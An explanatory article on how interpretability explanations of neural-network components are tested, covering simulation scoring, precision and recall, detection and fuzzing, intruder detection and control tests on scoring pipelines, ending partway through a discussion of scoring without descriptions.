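# Testing interpretability explanations by how well they predict model behaviour

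## From taking a network apart to testing a description of its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers choose the training procedure that sets the weights automatically, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. Researchers try to recover those rules by splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then testing the description.

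*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. On this view, an explanation is a claim about what a part of a model does, or why the model behaved as it did, and it must be specific enough to be wrong.

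### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for one layer is:

new list = old list + attention(old list) + MLP(old list + attention(old list))

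Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities. Given the prompt "The year after 2000 is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "2001".

Each layer adds two terms, one from attention and one from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention term comes from several attention heads running in parallel. Each head computes how much weight each position in the text should give to the others, and moves information between positions according to those weights. The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is the value of one neuron. That value is called the neuron's activation on the token, and researchers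 say the neuron fires when it is high.

Attention heads and neurons are both components, the general word for the parts researchers divide a network into. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a small example that handles repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token onto the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. A head in a later layer, working at the second B, uses this information to find the position of C and retrieve C.

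Unlike a neuroscientist studying a living brain, a researcher can see every activation in a model and overwrite it while the model runs, which is called an intervention. Ablation removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and patching replaces it with its value from another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running "the capital of France is" with activations taken from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component carries something that the difference depends on. The experiment doesn't test what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

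### Choosing the parts

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into simpler parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Early work started with neurons, which seem the obvious parts, but most of them are hard to describe. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem, and whole layers seem too coarse.

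One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. But Bricken and colleagues also show that training can produce mixed neurons without any superposition. In a simple example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give the correct token full probability on A, but must split its probability equally among three tokens on the other texts. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron that fires on both, even though that neuron is harder to describe.

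The most common alternative to neurons comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few units drawn from a large set. For a list of activations x it learns an approximation

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero. The units are called features. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 features, many of which had a more uniform meaning than the neurons did.

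Features are still only candidates. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features had therefore missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Which features an autoencoder finds also depends on the data used to train it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "feature" is also ambiguous, since it sometimes refers to a part inside the model and sometimes to the thing in the world that the part represents. The name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", for example, already assumes a hypothesis about what the part represents.

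### Drafting a description

A researcher might collect the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, find 2000, 2001 and 2003 among them, and describe the neuron as responding to "years between 2000 and 2003". This example, from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), will illustrate every kind of test.

The simplest way to draft a description of a component is to look for what its top inputs have in common, and language models can do this at scale. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* summarises the work. One known weakness of the method is that people tend to find the concepts they already have. They also find plausible patterns for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space, so a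 neat description is poor evidence that the component is a real unit of the computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

The inputs that activate a component most strongly don't show what effects it has. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model to capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and its inputs would be identical in both cases.

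Researchers can therefore draft a description from the component's effect on output, by checking which tokens it makes more likely or by amplifying it and observing what the model writes. This is much easier for some features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, though the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions drafted from inputs failed to capture features' effects on output. Descriptions drafted from outputs captured those effects better, and combining the two kinds of description worked best on tests of both inputs and outputs.

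### Plausible and faithful explanations

Either route can produce an explanation that sounds right but is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

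Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misreports what the model relied on.

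The argument against ratings is strong, but it leaves room for human predictors. Jacovi and Goldberg mention having a person predict the model's decision from an input and an explanation, without access to the model. A plausible explanation may sway the person, but the prediction is checked against the model's actual decision. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so they ask for a measure of how faithful an explanation is. Most later metrics measure this, each with its own working definition of faithfulness. Practice has been slower to change. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still complain that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is and pay less attention to whether it is faithful.

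### What counts as a test

For Sharkey and colleagues, validation comes down to whether the hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. Many researchers simply apply a second method of description and see whether it agrees with the first. The review lists more demanding forms:

- Predict a component's activation on various inputs, or predict what will happen elsewhere in the network after an ablation.
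- Predict and explain unusual failures, or use the explanation to construct an input that fools the network.
- Build a replacement part by hand from the explanation. One team did this for the curve detector in an image-recognition network.
- Try the method on a small network into whose weights people have written a known algorithm.
- Use the explanation for an engineering job, such as editing a model so that its behaviour changes in a predictable way.
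- Do such a job as well as the best rival methods, on real tasks that nobody chose to suit the technique.

Sharkey and colleagues treat the last as the highest standard, and report that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful when researchers applied it.

The list mixes what an explanation has to predict with how researchers know the right answer. The fourth item is about the latter, as are tests on model organisms, which are models that researchers build or fine-tune to have a known property. In most tests, the explanation has to predict a component's activation, the effect of an intervention, or the model's output on a new input. The neuron for "years between 2000 and 2003" shows how much these three targets differ.

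The first kind of test checks activation. Huang and colleagues treat the description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in a certain set and on no others. The set is endless because it includes phrases like "the year before 2002", so the tester samples from it, for example by taking the four years, and adds strings that should leave the neuron silent, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". The description covers too much if the neuron stays silent on "2001", and it leaves something out if the neuron fires on "pizza". The tester also has to decide how to read the English, because "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues include them. In a widely used variant, simulation scoring, a language model predicts the size of each activation from the description.

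A neuron could pass this test perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes, because networks often contain information that they don't use for the task at hand. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore insist on separating information that a network represents from information that it uses. Telling which applies requires an intervention. For the year neuron, Huang and colleagues propose prompts of the form "The year after … is". The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2023 is", but sets the neuron to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the output should be 2001.

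An output of 2024 would mean that, for this task, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects the answer. Any third answer would mean that the neuron affects the result, but not in the way the description predicted. Hu and colleagues likewise distinguish showing that a component is causally relevant from identifying its causal role. The test also uses a strong reading of the description. A neuron that fired equally for all four years would fit the words "years between 2000 and 2003" but would still fail, because its value would not distinguish 2000 from 2002. Failure on one task does not rule out the description, since the model might use the neuron for something else. Huang and colleagues treat each failed task as reducing confidence in the description, and a single success as strong evidence for it.

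Predicting the model's output is harder to set up, because the description of one neuron rarely implies anything about what the model will write. Someone has to add a claim about what depends on the neuron. Suppose a researcher believes that the model leans on it for arithmetic with dates, and will therefore make more mistakes with 2004 than with 2002. An observer who knows this should be better at guessing where the model goes wrong. The comparison is essential. Anybody can guess that a good model will continue "The year after 2002 is" with 2003, and a correct guess of that sort is no credit to the explanation. Barez and colleagues accordingly define the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

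P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

This gain over a predictor who has the same information except the explanation is called uplift.

### After a failed test

Suppose the year neuron does fire on "pizza". The researcher could amend the description to "years between 2000 and 2003, and pizza", or decide that the neuron mixes two unrelated things and that the network needs a different decomposition, perhaps into SAE features. The researcher often can't tell from the failure alone whether to change the description or the decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues draw their three steps as a cycle because a failure can lead back to either one.

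Huang and colleagues audited the neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote and found that they performed badly. The wording may be partly to blame. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and for one that reads "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on 1995. But they also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, whereas changing whole layers of neurons did. Better wording would not fix that, so this result counts against using the single neuron as the unit to describe.

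Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis from the start and testing it against neighbouring levels. When a single neuron seems to explain something, they would check whether the surrounding population also carries the information, and when a pattern across many neurons seems to explain it, whether a few of them would be enough. They also warn that the experiment itself can mislead. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input, so removing a head that plays a real role may have only a small effect. Large effects can mislead too. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover, which suggests that the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

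Researchers have begun to automate the cycle. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions based on the neurons' responses. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses similar feedback to separate the several meanings of polysemantic neurons. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built an agent that observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it causally, and they tried it on 84 circuits with 163 annotated components (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). All three systems take the components as given, so a failed test can only lead to a new description. This is a limitation because a description that gains a clause after every failure may eventually fit a neuron that was a poor unit of analysis from the start.

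Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct set of parts. Much of the field talks as if it does, but Williams and colleagues doubt it, noting that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any of these as the only real level. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. By that standard, researchers would choose between neurons and features using the same kinds of test they use to choose between two descriptions of a neuron.

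## Predicting when a component activates

OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind in 2023, alongside its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, and most later tests copy it or try to fix it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that two scoring systems dominate current practice, OpenAI's and a cheaper successor from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

### Explain, simulate and score

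OpenAI's procedure uses GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, as the subject model and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description. The simulator then received the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted the activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score compares these predictions with the real activations.

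Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the simulator assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and that the predicted activation is the mean of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator puts half the probability on 8 and half on 10, the predicted activation is 9.

The score itself is the Pearson correlation between real activations a and simulated activations s over all the tokens:

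r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. Suppose the neuron for "years between 2000 and 2003" processes the following words, with invented numbers:

| Token | From | 2001 | to | 2003 | prices | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The real values average 2 and the simulated ones average 3. Multiplying the two deviations from these averages at each token and adding the products gives 6 + 36 + 6 + 12 + 6 + 6 = 72. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the real values and 108 for the simulated ones, so r = 72 / √(56 × 108), or about 0.93. The correlation is slightly below 1 because the simulator predicted the same activation on 2003 as on 2001, while the real activations differed.

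Dividing every prediction by 9 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The numerator falls from 72 to 8, the denominator also shrinks ninefold, and the score is still 0.93. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves the score unchanged, because the average moves by the same amount. This is convenient, since the simulator's scale from 0 to 10 isn't the neuron's scale. But it also means a simulator can get the strength of every activation wrong by the same factor and still score a perfect 1.

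OpenAI used the correlation in place of ablation scoring, a more demanding test that took too much computation to run widely. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, ablation scoring replaces the neuron's real values with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs. The score is 1 if GPT-2's output probabilities don't change at all, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than holding the neuron at its average. OpenAI found that the correlation tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

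Most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, and Lee and colleagues, who used a weaker simulator, got about 0.12 on a random sample from all layers. Scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer model and fell sharply with the size of the subject model.

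OpenAI got much higher scores by adjusting the component to fit its description. The researchers started with a random direction in layer 10's activation space, then alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to raise its score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions averaged 0.718. This gives some support to the view that neurons are the wrong units, but a search for high scores will find directions that are easy to describe whether or not GPT-2 uses them.

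### Too broad and too narrow

A correlation doesn't reveal in which way a description is wrong. For that, researchers usually reduce each activation to on or off and compute two proportions:

- Precision is the share of texts fitting the description on which the component fires. It falls when the description is too broad.
- Recall is the share of texts on which the component fires that fit the description. It falls when the description is too narrow.

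The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on pets, so it fires on the first three.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
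| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

Researchers often check a description of a neuron by showing people the inputs on which the neuron fires most strongly and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so "animal" would pass as a description of a neuron that fires only on pets. A test that measured only precision would accept "dog" for the same neuron.

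In 2023, Huang and colleagues used these measures to audit OpenAI's best descriptions. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

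Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. The descriptions contained information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But about a third of the strings that should have made a neuron fire did not, and the description missed half of the strings that did. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself".

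The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original scores. This may be partly because all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. Even so, among these neurons, which OpenAI considered well explained, a higher original score did not indicate a more accurate description.

Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons with similar descriptions. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so with that many neurons, choosing them by description added very little.

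### Why the original score missed these errors

The correlation can catch an overbroad description only if the test excerpts contain something that the description wrongly includes. In the invented sentence above, the broad description "numbers" would score 0.93, the same as the correct one, because years are the only numbers in it. Suppose the sentence ended with "40", where the neuron does not activate but the simulator working from "numbers" predicts 9. The score for "numbers" would fall to 0.68, while the correct description would still score 0.93.

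OpenAI's samples rarely did. Huang and colleagues note that each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. They consider a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", and there the simulator is right. The error can come to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a share p of the corpus contains it, the chance of that is

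1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For a word found in one excerpt out of a thousand, this probability is about 0.5%, so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers still gets a perfect score 199 times out of 200. The calculation ignores the possibility that "2001" appears alongside "2000" in a top excerpt, so it slightly underestimates the chance of catching the error when the two words often occur together. Taking more random excerpts would help only slowly, since at this frequency it takes about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including "2001" even once.

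Descriptions that are too narrow are easier to catch if the text they leave out activates the neuron strongly, because that text will appear in the top excerpts. If the neuron fired equally on "2000" and "2001" but the description mentioned only 2000, the simulator would predict zero at "2001" and the score would drop. This check also misses text that activates the neuron more weakly.

Sampling test strings from the description solves the first problem. If the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", about half the strings contain "2001", however rare the word is in the corpus, so measured precision is about 0.5. A sample of 20 strings would very likely reveal the error.

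But tests on generated strings can miss the opposite error, a description that is too specific. If the neuron fires on both years and the description mentions only 2000, every generated string contains "2000", so the neuron fires every time and precision is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests relying only on generated inputs favour such descriptions. Huang and colleagues avoided this by taking their second set of strings from those that had activated the neuron.

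Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the sampling problem. For neurons with a suitable concept, they roughly doubled the set of inputs counted as examples of the concept by adding random ones, then checked whether the score fell. The correlation fell for over 99% of neurons when computed on all the inputs, but for only about 60% when computed on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. The problem was therefore the sample rather than the correlation, which was the best of the metrics they compared at picking out the right description for neurons whose function was known.

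### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. This seems wasteful for SAE features, since a feature is inactive on almost all text and the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI therefore replaced simulation with simpler yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

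In detection, a language model (the scorer) reads the description and several whole excerpts, then predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI's first version, from July 2024, used seven activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Five had marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and two had marks on random other tokens. Both tests therefore cover weak activations as well as strong ones, unlike OpenAI's top excerpts.

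Detection can show that a description names the wrong kinds of text, and fuzzing can show that it picks the wrong word within a text, but neither can show both. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer easily recognised the verbs once they were marked, but such verbs occur in nearly every sentence, so the label didn't help it choose between sentences.

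Neither test is good at catching descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it is described only as firing on "stop". In fuzzing, the scorer can still tell that a mark on "stop" in an activating excerpt is correct and a mark on a random word is wrong. In detection, the scorer is also nearly always right, because the non-activating excerpts are random text that seldom contains "stop". Paulo and colleagues note that random non-activating text can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, which was also the problem with the five random excerpts.

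They compared the scores on 800 descriptions of features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and included two other methods. Embedding scoring measures how similar the description is to each excerpt, using a small model that turns text into lists of numbers. Surprisal scoring measures how much the description helps a language model predict the excerpt's words. The table lists the rank correlation for each pair of scores, from highest to lowest.

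| Pair of scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Embedding and surprisal | 0.79 |
| Simulation and fuzzing | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing and detection | 0.73 |
| Detection and embedding | 0.71 |
| Detection and surprisal | 0.62 |
| Simulation and detection | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing and embedding | 0.41 |
| Fuzzing and surprisal | 0.30 |
| Simulation and embedding | 0.28 |
| Simulation and surprisal | 0.15 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree fairly well because both depend on locating the right token. Detection, embedding and surprisal depend more on the surrounding text, and they agree better with one another than with simulation.

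Individual features can still score very differently on fuzzing and simulation. One that fires on web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing was easy because the marked text was either part of a link or obviously not. The simulator had to predict which parts of the address the feature would fire on, and the description didn't specify them. The description would be good enough for finding documents that involve the feature, but not for predicting its activation on each token.

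People rated how well each of 81 descriptions matched text that activated its feature. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations don't settle which score to prefer, because ratings based on activating text also fail to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

Lower cost probably did more to spread the new tests. Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with the same model as scorer, fuzzing and detection cost about a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation. EleutherAI put the price of describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, against about $200,000 for earlier methods, though part of that saving came from switching to open models.

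These tests are still in everyday use in late 2026. *DECODE* (2026), for instance, reports fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for every feature it studies. Guessing scores 0.5 on all three, so a score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than chance. The scores are also somewhat unreliable. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds that a scorer can get much of its score from stored test items without any description, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline.

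### Better explainers

Some of the low scores in 2023 came from poor descriptions rather than inexplicable neurons. OpenAI gave its explainer a long list of tokens and activation values. Lee and colleagues replaced the list with ordinary text followed by the words that activated the neuron most. This cut the prompt's length by more than half. It also raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

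Choi and colleagues got much better results in 2024. They trained a small model as the simulator, which made scoring cheap enough to generate 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", while a lower-scoring one described mentions of stability and reliability. They also trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. They described all 458,752 neurons for about five cents each, and the descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

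This doesn't mean the explainer described the neurons more accurately than people did. Choi and colleagues selected descriptions by their simulation score on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, so an overbroad description was as unlikely to be caught as in 2023. An explainer trained on the selected descriptions will also learn any errors that the score doesn't penalise.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *FADE* when they tested these descriptions with other metrics. One of these, purity, measures how far strong activations are reserved for the described concept. A language model judges whether each of a set of natural texts expresses the concept, and the researchers rank the texts by how strongly they activate the component. For each text that expresses the concept, they take all the texts ranked at or above it and compute the share that express the concept. Purity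 is the average of these shares. If four texts, from strongest activation to weakest, are a match, a miss, a match and a miss, the shares are 1 and ⅔, so the purity is about 0.83.

Puri and colleagues predict the concept from the activation, whereas Huang and colleagues predict the activation from the description, so precision means something different in each paper. Low purity mostly indicates that the component fires on things the description omits, which Huang and colleagues would record as low recall. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, and purity was worse in the top tenth by simulation score than in the sample as a whole.

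Clarity, a second metric in *FADE*, measures whether texts that a language model writes from the description activate the component more than random text does. One feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". Its purity was high because few of the sampled natural texts mentioned any other kind of belt, but its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing.

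Showing the explainer a wider range of activating text can reduce omissions, but it sometimes makes the explanation worse. Paulo and colleagues found that it raised average scores. For one feature, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, while examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another, the top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but with examples from the whole range the explainer wrote something vague about articles and prepositions, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

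More recent work trains explainers using how the component responds to text written from their descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that a public database labels as web development instructions. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. The trained explainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its typical objects, and text written from it activated the feature strongly. This is good evidence against the broad label, but it can't show that the feature responds only to what the new description covers, because of the argument about generated strings.

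*Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes descriptions as structured patterns rather than free English. This should reduce the disputes over wording that Huang and colleagues encountered, but the patterns still have to pass the same tests. The paper scores them with detection and the *FADE* metrics.

### Harder test examples

Improving the explainer doesn't fix a test whose questions are too easy. To catch overbroad descriptions, the scorer needs text that resembles the activating text but doesn't activate the feature. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested using text that activates neighbouring features, whose directions in activation space are similar. If one feature fires on "stop" after "don't" and its neighbour fires on "stop" in road signs, the description "stop" would wrongly predict that the first feature fires on the neighbour's excerpts. This method requires care because both features may fire on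 the same text, which early attempts didn't fully account for.

Researchers now use such examples alongside the random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 random excerpts where the feature is silent and, separately, on up to 50 where it is silent but a similar feature fires. Two language models from different developers each write descriptions and test the other's, which lowers the risk that a scorer does well only because it shares the explainer's tendencies.

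Neighbouring features can only test for confusions between concepts that the autoencoder has separated. Importance sampling instead draws from the whole dataset. Researchers pick informative inputs more often than chance would, then give those inputs less weight so that the result still estimates the correlation on the full dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) applies this to image-recognition networks with human raters. It uses 180 inputs per neuron and three raters, which costs about $2.20 for each description tested, and the expected error in the estimated correlation is roughly 20 to 25%. This is practical for comparing methods on a sample of neurons, but not for checking hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

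### Scoring without a description

Even with perfectly chosen examples, a low score could mean either that the explainer wrote a bad description or that the component has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these two causes by leaving the description out. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five short excerpts and tries to find the odd one out. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth doesn't activate it at all. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

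Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though it was generally somewhat lower. This makes it less likely that language models were relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. However, the human sample was small and consisted of interpretability researchers.

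The same test can show whether a feature means the same thing when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly. Paulo and Belrose took all five excerpts from text that activated the feature, but drew the intruder from a different part of the activation range. If a feature marked only one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike and the scorer would have to guess. But Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest examples 51% of the time. So for many features, a description based on the strongest examples will be inaccurate for weaker ones, which fits the omissions that Huang and colleagues and Puri and colleagues found.

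They also tried a method that needs much less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether activating excerpts resemble one another more than they resemble non-activating ones. Its results were mostly close to chance and had a correlation of 0.48 with human accuracy, probably because the small model captured the general topic of an excerpt but little about the marked tokens.

Intruder detection is especially attractive when no one has the words to describe a feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on features from a protein model, and counts a feature as interpretable if the scorer finds the intruder at least half the time. But the test can't replace scoring descriptions, because it measures whether a component responds to a recognisable pattern, and someone who recognises the pattern may still describe it wrongly. Transluce,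 the research lab where Choi and colleagues did their work, has since released a simulator for SAE features that scores descriptions by the same kind of correlation OpenAI used in 2023.

A more demanding test of predicted activations is to substitute them for the real ones while the model runs, as in OpenAI's ablation scoring, but for a whole set of SAE features. If the predictions captured what mattered, the model should perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this gave mostly negative results.

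## Control tests on the scores themselves

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless description would have scored. For comparison, researchers have answered the test questions without the description, run the whole procedure on networks with random weights, and repeated the scoring after changing arbitrary choices.

### Removing the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tested how well a scorer could do on fuzzing without the description, by looking only at which tokens are marked. The test items came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, descriptions and past scoring runs. Chen used 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen SAE features from GPT-2 small.

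The software behind those runs marks tokens differently in activating and non-activating excerpts. In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest one. A non-activating excerpt has no such tokens, so the software marks some arbitrary ones. It sets the number by counting the tokens with any activation in each activating excerpt, averaging the counts and rounding up.

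Suppose a feature typically has an activation of 8 on one token and 2 on the next. The second token falls below the threshold of 2.4, so each activating excerpt gets one mark. But each non-activating excerpt gets two marks, because both tokens count as active. Anyone who notices this can answer every question by counting the marks. One of the stored runs has this pattern, and counting gets all 25 of its items right.

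Across the GPT-2 runs, activating excerpts have 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones have 3.6. Chen's counting rule is to answer "no" if an excerpt has the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts, so always answering "yes" scores 0.5. The counting rule scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions.

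The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen told it how many marks to look for. Another version instead answers "no" to whichever excerpts in a run have the most marks. It still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 newer runs for the model Gemma 2 2B, this comparison was inconclusive.

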